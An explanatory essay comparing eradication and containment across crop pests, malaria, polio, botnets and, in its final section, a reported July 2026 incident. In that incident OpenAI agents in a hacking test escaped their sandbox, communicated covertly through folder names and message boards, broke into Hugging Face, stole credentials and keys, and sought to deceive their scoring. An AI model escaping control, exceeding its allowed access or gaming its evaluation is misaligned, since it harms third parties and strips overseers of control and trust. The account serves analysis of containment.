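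The results in Arizona fit this reasoning. Tabashnik and colleagues combined computer simulations with 21 years of field data and found that the two methods reinforced each other. They estimate that the state's bollworm population fell from over two billion in 2005 to zero in 2013. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the insect eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. Farmers saved $192 million between 2014 and 2019, and Arizona growers now use 82 per cent less insecticide against all cotton pests, partly because the pink bollworm is gone. In public health terms this was elimination rather than eradication, since the insect is still common in other countries.

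Giving up the refuges was risky because, if the sterile moth releases had failed or lost funding, Arizona would have had Bt cotton everywhere and few susceptible moths to dilute resistance.

### The same insect in India and China

India planted Bt cotton on nearly all its cotton land without mass releases of sterile moths. The government required refuges on at least 20 per cent of the area, but farmers widely ignored the rule. Legal planting began in 2002, with cotton that produced one toxin. Researchers first found resistance in pink bollworms collected in 2008 in the western state of Gujarat. Killing half of them took 42 to 47 times the normal dose, according to *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*. No major change in policy followed, and by 2010 resistance had appeared in two neighbouring states.

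Indian farmers had been using a second toxin alongside the first since 2006. It remained effective only a little longer, and by 2015 resistance to the two-toxin cotton was widespread. Two toxins should be much harder to overcome than one, for the same reason that two drugs are, but India had already grown cotton with the first toxin alone for four years. Wherever insects already resisted that toxin, the new cotton depended on the second.

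The cotton scientist Keshav Kranthi adds a cause peculiar to India, where companies sell Bt cotton only as hybrids. In two-toxin hybrids, about 56 per cent of the seeds in a single boll contain both toxins, 38 per cent contain one and 6 per cent contain neither. A larva that moves between seeds may therefore get a weak dose, which the refuge strategy tries to avoid. Kranthi also blames poor refuge seed and a long growing season, which gave the insect extra generations in which to adapt.

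China had no compulsory refuges either, and between 2008 and 2010 tests in the Yangtze River Valley detected a small rise in resistance. Farmers unintentionally reversed it when they began to buy second-generation hybrid seed, which was cheaper and yielded well. About a quarter of the plants grown from this seed have no toxin, so they served as a refuge. Resistance fell, and the insects were still susceptible in 2017. Containment has therefore worked in China, in the sense that the pest survives but farmers can control it.

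The pink bollworm probably came from somewhere near India, and an invading population often carries less genetic variety than the one it left, so American bollworms may have been less likely to evolve resistance. Fabrick and colleagues tested this by comparing resistant insects from Indian fields with American and Chinese insects that researchers had bred for resistance in the laboratory. Mutations in the same genes were responsible in all three countries, and Fabrick's team concludes that management explains the different outcomes. The comparison shows that American bollworms could become resistant, but not that resistant variants were equally common everywhere at the start, so luck may have played some part in the American campaign's success.

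India's national agricultural research council announced in July that one of its institutes was passing a new toxin gene to a seed company, for use against bollworms that resist the two-toxin cotton (ICAR, 2026). Without refuges or sterile moths, the new toxin will select for resistance as the others did.

### Malaria in the Mekong: resistance as a reason to eliminate

Drug resistance on the border between Thailand and Cambodia led health officials to try to eliminate malaria there. Parasites resistant to two older drugs, chloroquine and sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine, had emerged in the area and spread as far as Africa, and millions of people died as a result. By 2009 doctors in western Cambodia were finding that artemisinin drugs, on which the best remaining treatments depend, took longer to clear parasites from the blood than in other countries, and no replacement was close. *Safety and effectiveness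 of mass drug administration to accelerate elimination*, a report on a trial in four villages in eastern Myanmar, concludes, as many officials had, that the best way to keep resistant parasites out of Africa was to rid the Mekong region quickly of *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite.

The experiments on malaria in mice, in which light treatment kept resistant parasites rare, give only limited support to the opposite policy. Susceptible parasites can crowd out resistant ones only in a patient who carries both, and few people do where malaria is fairly uncommon. Falciparum malaria can also kill an untreated patient within days, so doctors can't leave some of the infection untreated to suppress the resistant parasites.

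Maude, Pontavornpinyo and colleagues (2009), in *The last man standing is the most resistant*, modelled malaria elimination in western Cambodia. At the start of the simulation, 7.5 per cent of people have malaria in the high season, and about a tenth of infections are resistant. Many patients take an artemisinin drug alone, often in courses that are too short. If this continues, malaria becomes twice as common by 2030 and almost all of it is resistant. If patients instead take artemisinin with a second drug, malaria disappears after an average of 3.4 years, because the resistance is only partial and the combination still cures resistant infections, though more slowly.

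The title refers to the rise in resistance as infections fall towards zero. Susceptible infections clear up faster, so the resistant share climbs from 10 to 82 per cent just before elimination. In 58 per cent of the simulations that included chance, it reached 100 per cent. Suppose a programme reduces 1,000 infections, about 100 of them resistant, to ten, of which eight are resistant. If funding then runs out and malaria returns to its old level, about 800 of the 1,000 infections will be resistant. Maude and colleagues therefore warn that a campaign that stops early could leave a higher proportion of resistant infections than no campaign.

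This is the same danger that advocates of containment see in aggressive cancer treatment. But in this model doing nothing also leads to nearly complete resistance by 2030, because patients keep taking artemisinin alone. An abandoned campaign would hasten an outcome that restraint could not have prevented. The warning would matter more where resistance was stable or falling. In the model, resistant infections stop spreading only if resistance reduces the parasite's fitness by 7.5 per cent or more.

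Elimination in the model also depends heavily on how well the health system works. If the combination reaches less than 47 per cent of patients, elimination takes more than a decade, and below 28 per cent it never happens. Doubling the delay before treatment, from 16 days to 32, more than triples the time to elimination. A single three-month drive to find and treat infected people reduces resistant infections by about a third at best, after which they rise again.

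The countries of the region committed to eliminating falciparum malaria by 2023 and all malaria by 2030, according to *Antimalarial chemoprophylaxis for forest goers in southeast Asia*. They missed the first target, and the combination treatments began to fail as resistance spread. Cases still fell by 70 per cent between 2012 and 2024, according to *Elimination in the Greater Mekong Subregion*, a summary by the Asia Pacific Leaders Malaria Alliance (APLMA). Cambodia had fewer than 5,000 cases in 2021, and the Mekong Malaria Elimination Programme's *Epidemiology summary* lists 59 for July to September 2024. Maude and colleagues had expected elimination much sooner, but the parasites did not escape the campaign by becoming resistant, as the Indian bollworms did.

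Most of the remaining malaria is in Myanmar. Cases there fell by 88 per cent and deaths by 97 per cent between 2012 and 2021, but clinics found and treated 126,562 cases in the first eight months of 2025, according to The Star's *Over 126,000 malaria cases reported in Myanmar from Jan to Aug* (2025). *Re-emergence of malaria in Karen State, Myanmar* (2026), a study of an area on the Thai border, attributes the resurgence there mainly to interrupted diagnosis and treatment, first during the COVID-19 pandemic and then because of fighting. The wide spread of one parasite lineage probably contributed too. By 2024 cases in Karen State were falling again and hardly anyone was dying of malaria.

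The regional total remains high. WHO's *Mekong Malaria Elimination Programme epidemiology summary, volume 30, April-June 2025* counts 73,029 cases in those three months. Falciparum and mixed infections were 61 per cent below the same period of 2024, while testing had fallen by only 7 per cent, so the decline is probably real. (The summary also gives falls of 16 per cent for the other main parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, and 10 per cent for all cases. These figures can't all be right, because a total can't fall by less than each of its main parts.)

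In Myanmar, vivax made up 86 per cent of malaria cases in early 2024, although the data were incomplete. It can lie dormant for months in the liver, where most malaria drugs do not kill it, and then cause a new attack. A campaign could therefore remove the resistant falciparum parasites that prompted it and still be far from eliminating malaria.

### Polio: a vaccine that can start outbreaks

Polio campaigns face a different problem, because their main tool, the oral vaccine, can give rise to the disease. The vaccine contains live, weakened virus that multiplies in a child's gut. It gives long-lasting protection against paralysis, and vaccinated children also pass the virus on to others. The virus soon dies out where most children are immune, but if many are not, it can circulate for months, mutate and regain the ability to paralyse.

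The *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* for 2017 and 2018 explains how laboratories track this process. About ten letters change each year in the gene for one of the virus's outer proteins. Laboratories call a strain of type 2, one of the three types of poliovirus, vaccine-derived once six letters differ from the vaccine, which takes roughly seven months of spread. The vaccine therefore adds to the supply of variants, which are dangerous because they can paralyse people, not because they resist the vaccine.

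Jorba, Diop and colleagues (2019) report that wild polio cases had fallen by more than 99.99 per cent since the global campaign began in 1988. Officials certified the eradication of wild type 2 virus in 2015 and of type 3 in 2019. Wild type 2 had not caused a case since 1999, so by 2015 children needed protection from type 2 only because the vaccine given to other children still contained it. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that health workers had found 686 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived virus since 2006, and that type 2 had caused more than 97 per cent of them.

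In April 2016 every country that used the oral vaccine switched to a version without type 2. They had to switch at nearly the same time, because vaccine virus from a country that kept using the old version could have spread among children in neighbouring countries who were no longer immune. They also gave children one injection of a killed vaccine, which protects against paralysis but does much less to stop infection in the gut.

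Forecasters expected type 2 outbreaks to decline towards zero within four years if health workers controlled each one quickly. Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020) found that outbreaks were more numerous and widespread than forecast. The wild virus had gone, but children vaccinated just before the switch were still shedding type 2 vaccine virus, and every month more babies were born without gut immunity to it. The best way to stop an outbreak was to give children without this immunity the old type 2 oral vaccine, which worked if a campaign reached enough of them. Bigouette, Henderson and colleagues (2023) explain that campaigns that missed too many could give rise to new vaccine-derived strains.

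Since 2021 health workers have responded to type 2 outbreaks with a redesigned oral vaccine. It is genetically more stable, so it is less likely to regain the power to paralyse, but some risk remains. Manufacturing delays have limited supply at times, including in early 2024, according to the *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* for January 2023 to June 2024.

Wild type 1 poliovirus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 polio cases in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). By 1 December 2026 it had recorded 11 cases that year, nine of them in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). But Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025. Afghan officials quoted in Xinhua's *Afghanistan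 registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. The two countries have had 53 cases so far in 2026, against 52 in all of 2025, so Pakistan's improvement has not brought the wild virus closer to extinction.

### Control or eradication of polio

In *Is Polio Eradication Realistic?*, published in *Science* in 2006, Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner argued that the world should settle for controlling polio. Arita and Fenner had helped lead the eradication of smallpox, so they did not oppose eradication on principle. The last few cases of polio are extremely expensive to prevent, and poor countries could save more lives by spending the same money on other diseases.

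Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in *The Lancet* in 2007 that controlling polio would not stay cheap. In their model, based on the parts of India where polio was still endemic, even a small drop in vaccination could lead to a large outbreak, because the number of unprotected children builds up from year to year. A country with few cases is always tempted to spend less on vaccination, so control might mean repeated epidemics and emergency campaigns. India's experience supports their view to some extent, since the country kept up intensive vaccination and recorded its last case of wild polio in 2011.

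Vaccine-derived outbreaks have since complicated the choice. As long as countries use the oral vaccine, some children will be at risk from it, and permanent control would make that risk permanent unless every country could afford to rely on the injected vaccine. Eradication would allow countries to stop using the oral vaccine. But the 2016 switch shows that stopping can go badly when vaccination is patchy, and the campaign will eventually have to repeat the switch for types 1 and 3. Arita and colleagues were right to doubt that the end was near, but that does not make control the better policy, because nobody has shown how to keep cases this low for decades with less effort.

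### What separated success from failure

The bollworm campaign combined methods that did not share a weakness. Insects in India could escape both toxins by changing their gut proteins, but no such change would have helped them against sterile mates. Bed nets are similarly useful against malaria because drug resistance does not help a parasite get past a net. In the model by Maude and colleagues, nets that reduced transmission by 30 per cent for about four years roughly halved the time to elimination. Nets would do little, however, against some mosquitoes in the region that bite early in the evening, before people are in bed. The polio campaign also has two kinds of vaccine, but they are poor substitutes for each other where the virus persists, because the injected one does little to stop it from spreading.

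Finding the last survivors was also much easier with moths than with malaria or polio. Growers hung sticky traps baited with synthetic female scent, and dye inside the sterile moths distinguished them from wild ones. *Field Longevity of a Fluorescent Protein Marker in an Engineered Strain* explains that a wild moth in a trap usually set off a large and expensive release of sterile moths around the spot. Mistaking a sterile moth for a wild one could therefore waste money, while the opposite mistake could leave wild moths to breed, so the researchers tested a genetic marker as a more reliable label than dye. Many people who carry malaria or polio feel well, which makes them hard to find. In the Mekong region, much of the remaining malaria is in people who visit or live in forests, often with too few parasites in their blood to make them ill. Wild type 1 poliovirus paralyses only about one in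 200 of the people it infects, so Afghanistan's 42 cases suggest roughly 8,000 infections. Testing sewage can reveal the virus before anyone is paralysed, but it cannot identify who is carrying it.

The bollworm campaign could also protect the area it had cleared. Pink bollworms have lived on wild cotton in southern Florida for more than 80 years, according to the *PPQ 2025 Annual Report* from APHIS, the US plant and animal health agency. Florida restricts commercial cotton there, and in 2025 surveyors found no pink bollworms in 83,380 acres of cotton farther north. APHIS has been trying to eradicate another cotton pest, the boll weevil, since the early 1980s. It has cleared 99.5 per cent of the country's cotton land, but the weevil persists in southern Texas, next to a Mexican state where it is still active. A barrier can also fail after decades, as happened with the screwworm, a fly whose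 larvae eat the flesh of living cattle. Sterile flies helped remove it from the United States, and it stayed behind a barrier in Panama until late 2024. It then spread north through Mexico and reached Texas in June 2026, according to KLKN-TV's *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after cattle threat was largely eradicated*. Afghanistan and Pakistan have no such barrier between them, so the two governments plan to vaccinate children against polio at the same time in December 2026.

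All this has to continue when the threat has almost gone and other needs seem more urgent. Cotton growers paid most of the bollworm programme's operating costs, and they had good reason to persist because they received the savings. The people who would benefit most from ending malaria in Myanmar are poor, and much of the benefit would go to Africans who would never be exposed to a resistant parasite. APLMA's *Asia Pacific Secures Malaria Gains Amid Global Setbacks* (2025) reports that less than half of the essential funding was available in 2024. If governments cut malaria budgets further because cases are falling, they risk stopping when the remaining parasites are the most resistant.

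## Does a contained threat stay contained? Computer worms and botnets

Anyone who contains a threat without eradicating it has to keep what remains in check for as long as it exists. Computer security offers several tests of whether people can do this, because defenders have often cut criminals off from hijacked machines without being able to clean the machines. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without any help from users. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that a person or group controls remotely, often to send spam or to flood a website with so much traffic that it fails.

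Copies of a program are normally exact, so a worm does not mutate as it spreads. New variants come from people, who can study a countermeasure and write a version that evades it.

### Conficker and its versions

In October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that let attackers run programs on other people's computers. Conficker, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared a month later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how fast it spread. Until six o'clock one evening, one research institute's monitor recorded about 3,000 attempted break-ins an hour, mostly from older malicious programs. By nine the next morning the rate was 115,000 an hour. In January 2009 about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

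Every day, each computer infected with Conficker generated a new list of 250 web addresses and tried them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of these addresses to reach the machines, while defenders had to block all 250. Researchers worked out how the worm made its lists. In early 2009 they joined Microsoft and the companies that run domains such as .com to form the Conficker Working Group, which registered the addresses before the author could. The group pointed the addresses at its own servers, called sinkholes, which recorded the infected machines that made contact, but the author kept releasing new versions of the worm.

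| Version | First seen | What was new | What it helped the author get round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | Spread through the Windows flaw and tried 250 addresses a day | – |
| B | December 2008 | Also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, and disabled anti-virus programs | The Windows repair and clean-up tools |
| B++ | February 2009 | Could receive updates without visiting a listed address | Blocked addresses |
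| C | Late February 2009 | Chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and let infected machines update one another directly | Blocked addresses |
| E | April 2009 | Installed spam software and a fake anti-virus program on machines that had version C | – |

To block 50,000 addresses a day, the group needed help from the operators of more than 100 national domains, and had less than three weeks to get it. Most operators agreed. But two mistakes in March each left an address free, and the author moved nearly a million machines to version C. When those machines began trying the longer list on 1 April, the group had blocked every address on it. A week later the author reached them through their direct links and installed the fake anti-virus program. This was the last thing the author is known to have done with Conficker.

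The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. They thought their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Some doubted that a complete clean-up was ever realistic. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers still carried version A or B. The Working Group had discussed an "endgame" since February 2009 without finding one, and most members expected to keep blocking addresses for as long as the threat remained. Some national operators had already said they would stop blocking version C.

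### Six years of clean-up

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses sinkhole records to track the Conficker botnet in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suited the study because its creators had abandoned it and no attacker was adding new versions, so its size depended on how fast it spread and how fast people removed it.

In most countries the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the author's last known act. The worm seems to have stopped growing because it had run out of unprotected machines. From then on the number fell by a roughly constant fraction, so that t weeks after a peak of H machines there were about

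H × e^(−γt)

In the median country γ was 0.009, which means infections fell by 37 per cent a year. The decline was about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up national centres to warn owners of infected machines, usually through their internet providers, and help them remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries, although there were too few of them to rule out a modest benefit. General habits, such as using unlicensed software, mattered more. Other things being equal, countries where unlicensed software was common had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries where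 it was rare, probably because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker even declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it infected. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others were infected again soon after cleaning their machines.

The defenders contained the harm from Conficker but not its spread, and the worm went on to infect most of the machines it could reach. In one respect they were better placed than a doctor, because millions of infected machines copied the worm for years without ever producing a version that could get round the blocked addresses. Bacteria or tumour cells would have kept generating variants, but Conficker needed its author to write new versions, and the author had lost contact with most of the machines.

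The defenders also needed some luck, because machines with version C could still update one another and the author might have been able to use them again. Members of the Working Group wondered whether the publicity had scared the author off. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake anti-virus program, which nearly a million users had bought, but Conficker was already in decline by then.

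The infected machines were also open to other criminals. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the internet addresses in their records of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's. Addresses can pass from one machine to another, but a day-by-day comparison still showed a 6 per cent overlap, which was surprisingly large for two programs that had each infected only a small share of internet users. Because a computer can run both programs, the neutralised worm did not keep the harmful one out in the way that susceptible cells can crowd out resistant ones.

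### Rapper Bot's devices and the rise of Aisuru

Some malicious programs compete for machines, especially routers, security cameras and other household devices that owners rarely update. In August 2025 US authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire, and seized its control servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that a rival botnet called Aisuru had competed with it for the same devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told the site that the remaining botnets had divided up Rapper Bot's devices. He said that cleaning a device did not help much because other malware would usually infect it within minutes after it was plugged back in.

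This resembles competitive release. The takedown freed nearly 95,000 devices, and Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CryptoRank. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* cites an estimate by the research group Black Lotus Labs that the average number of Aisuru devices active each day rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 over a few weeks in the same period. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000, or roughly a sixth of that increase. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of Aisuru's growth came from somewhere else.

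One likely source of Aisuru's devices was Totolink, a maker of cheap routers. Aisuru's operators had reportedly broken into Totolink's update server in April 2025 and used it to spread their program. *The Most Powerful Ever?*, a report by XLab, the Chinese security company that first described the botnet, put Aisuru at about 300,000 devices and found that it did not shrink after Totolink closed the hole. A Black Lotus Labs researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* still believes that the action against Rapper Bot helped Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf reach full strength. So the reports that Aisuru took over freed devices are credible, but they do not show that Aisuru would have stayed small if the police had left Rapper Bot alone.

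Leaving Rapper Bot alone would not have been much like adaptive therapy either, because in adaptive therapy the spared cells stay tolerable and treatable. Rapper Bot's customers were using it to attack people, and its operator could have made it harder to seize in the meantime. Police would have had to accept those attacks to keep perhaps 24,000 devices from a rival that was growing anyway.

Botnets can also compete by removing rivals, as well as by crowding them out. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that in March 2026 Nokia researchers found a new botnet that deletes rival programs from the television boxes it infects. Leaving a weak program in place to occupy a device would not stop such a botnet.

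### Which takedowns lasted

Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets of 2008, lost its control servers when the company that housed them went offline, but it returned after about two weeks. The security firm FireEye had been registering the addresses that the infected machines would try next. The Rendon Group reports that FireEye could not afford to continue, and Srizbi's authors regained control. The organisers of the Conficker campaign, which used much the same method, had this failure in mind. They persuaded ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, to waive its fees, and most of the companies registering the addresses did not charge either, so the campaign could afford to continue.

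Aisuru's return was slower and less complete. On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The security company Bitsight was already monitoring the orders that Aisuru's operators sent to infected devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports an average of 1,559 attack orders a day before the seizure and none for about three weeks after it. Orders resumed in April at an average of 521 a day and did not return to the old level in the following months. The operators tried 123 new control servers in one week after the seizure, then mostly used one at a time.

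Such a count covers only one botnet, and customers who want to attack a website can hire another. StormWall, which sells protection against these attacks, reported in June that the takedown had not improved the situation in Russia (CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026)). That conclusion is plausible, though StormWall has a commercial interest in it.

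Botnets without central servers are harder, but not impossible, to take down. Sality had been active since at least 2003, and its machines passed instructions directly to one another. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it on 31 August 2026. Each machine kept a list of others to contact, and CrowdStrike inserted false entries until more than 15,000 machines had lost touch with the network. The operator is still free, and the work of alerting the machines' owners has only begun, so it is too early to count this as a lasting success. Mozi, another botnet without central servers, received an update in late 2023 that disabled so many devices that observers widely described the takedown as complete. More than two years later, some devices were still spreading the program, although nobody was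 maintaining it.

In all these cases, many machines stayed infected or open to reinfection. Whether a takedown lasted depended mainly on whether defenders could keep the malware's authors away from those machines. That work has to continue, just as vaccination does in a country that has eliminated measles.

### When people supply the variants

The supply of vulnerable machines limits a botnet's growth. Conficker stopped growing when it ran short of them, and Aisuru and Rapper Bot competed for them. But criminals can enlarge the supply by finding new ways to reach devices. Kimwolf's operators infected more than two million unofficial Android television boxes that no other botnet had been able to reach, by going through services that route strangers' internet traffic through people's homes. The security firm Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat,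 but other botnets soon copied its method and competed for the same boxes. Consumers also enlarge the supply. A researcher quoted by CyberScoop says botnets are growing because "more and more people are buying weird internet-connected stuff".

Malware authors can also change their behaviour to avoid attention, whereas bacteria become harder to notice only if selection favours it. A second KrebsOnSecurity (2025) article, from late October, describes how Aisuru's operators turned from record-breaking attacks to quietly renting out infected devices to people who wanted to hide the origin of their traffic. Anyone who judged the botnet by its attacks would have thought it was shrinking. Sality may have lasted 23 years partly because it did little visible damage. CrowdStrike estimates that its operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency over roughly the last eight years of that period, enough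 to support one person with few expenses.

Smallpox now survives only in laboratories, but anyone can keep a copy of a program and run it again, so removing a botnet from every infected machine would not guarantee that it was gone for good. Mirai's developers released the code for their botnet of household devices in 2016, and Aisuru's developers built on it years later. Mirai's attack on Krebs's website in 2016 reached 620 gigabits a second, a record at the time. Aisuru reached 29.6 terabits a second in October 2025, nearly 48 times as much.

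Police can arrest a malware author, but medicine has no equivalent way to shut off the supply of mutations. Canadian and German authorities acted against suspected botnet operators at the same time as the March 2026 seizures. An arrest does the most damage to a botnet that needs constant orders and new control servers, as Aisuru does. It would have done much less to slow Conficker, which kept spreading for more than a year and a half without instructions from its author.

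## Removing escaped AI agents: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

When defenders find a countermeasure to malicious software, a person has to rewrite the software, but an AI agent can look for a way around the countermeasure without human help. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI cut off the agents' access twice. The first cutoff was partial and failed within days, and the second included shutting down a whole family of models.

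OpenAI describes both attempts in its technical report on the incident. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The first clean-up

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the data. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to test the limits of their abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and intended the agents to work separately. But they could all fetch software from a shared store on OpenAI's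 network.

In May, during training, an agent left a note in this store asking for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through the store, partly by using what they had read there. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A security alert the next day led staff to the test and its improvised message board, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

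On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigating the next day found an unauthorised account and programs that agents had installed. Over 5 and 6 July they took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator's control and built a replacement. This work wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

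### Why the message board came back

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI says the agents got back onto the internet at 00:06. By the following afternoon, agents were using the new store to communicate, this time by writing messages in folder names. The board that became the main one started late that evening, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages on it.

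These agents had no old messages to guide them, but the replacement store had other flaws, and the models had not changed. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its training had overlapped with the first message board. OpenAI later found in the training records that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that they did so more often as training went on. Wiping the board therefore removed the messages but probably left the tendency to write them, which was stored in the model's weights.

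The first clean-up failed because its fixes closed only particular routes, and agents found others by reasoning and experiment. An antibiotic fails differently, when bacteria that are already resistant spread as the others die. Neither investigation found that a resistant type of agent had existed beforehand and spread in this way.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers, download four private collections of code and gain administrator-level access to a group of its machines. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main board from 8 to 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

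By then the agents had a method for working out the answers to their tasks. They had also read a paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

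### What the agents left behind

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company had "eradicated the attacker's foothold", rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In public health terms this was elimination rather than eradication, because the source was still active elsewhere. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it.

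On 13 July, agents at OpenAI stole a digital key that let them create administrator credentials for the software store. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a copy of the key, along with code for using it, in a part of the store that needed no password. They used it to regain administrator control. Deleting their accounts would not have kept them out, because they could keep creating new credentials.

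Wijk and colleagues also found that a later set of agents had rediscovered the message board. These agents adopted a method that earlier agents had devised for signing messages to prove who wrote them. A leukaemia cell has to survive treatment to restart the disease, but the earlier agents did not have to survive, because their successors could use the notes and keys they had left.

A monitoring tool raised an alert just after noon on 19 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for some of the company's security tools.

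### From running agents to a model family

The next day OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in at Hugging Face and expanded its response from stopping one test to removing the models behind it.

| Date in July | What the company removed or blocked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | The first message board, exposed credentials and one route to administrator's control | The models, the impossible tasks and other flaws in the store |
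| 13 (Hugging Face) | The agents' access to Hugging Face | The agents at OpenAI and the material they had left there |
| 19–20 | The test runs, 22 administrator accounts, 311 storage areas used for messages and six computing environments that agents had created | The research model and its relatives |
| 23 | All reported activity by the model family, with its weights locked away | At least one version still in use |
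| 25 | All training and use of the research model and models derived from it | The version that staff had missed |
| 29 | That last version | Weights in restricted storage |

OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster and its databases, and removed the software store from the research system. It temporarily blocked all outgoing network connections from the agents' sandboxes.

Finding every version of the model took longer than stopping the agents. Developers save a model's weights at many stages of training, and each saved version, called a checkpoint, can run new agents. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, six days after staff had reported that all activity by the family had stopped. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint even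 though it was on the company's own computers, the easiest place for it to search. The technical report does not connect the checkpoint with any harm.

Even then, the removal did not cover every model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents, remained available to the public. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems during the test. The company also continued to prepare for the release of Astra, a relative of the model that had regained access on 19 July. Like smallpox, the research model is out of circulation but still in storage.

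OpenAI could do all this because the models ran on machines it could switch off. The agents also used another company's storage service and a customer's computing environment at a cloud provider, and they installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. But these outside systems only stored data or carried out commands from agents at OpenAI. The technical report describes no case in which agents copied a model's weights to an outside machine, so shutting down the models also stopped the commands to any program still running elsewhere.

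The agents did not reproduce either. OpenAI's researchers launched them, and each stopped when its run ended, so the incident provides no evidence of natural selection among AI systems that copy themselves. Nor did the agents hold one another back the way susceptible and resistant cells can. They sometimes got in each other's way, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, so sparing some of these agents would probably have helped the rest.

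### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to study a period ending on 13 July, so their investigation covers neither the agents' return on 19 July nor the final clean-up. The evidence for both comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, mentions no further return, but it came only four weeks after OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint.

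The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

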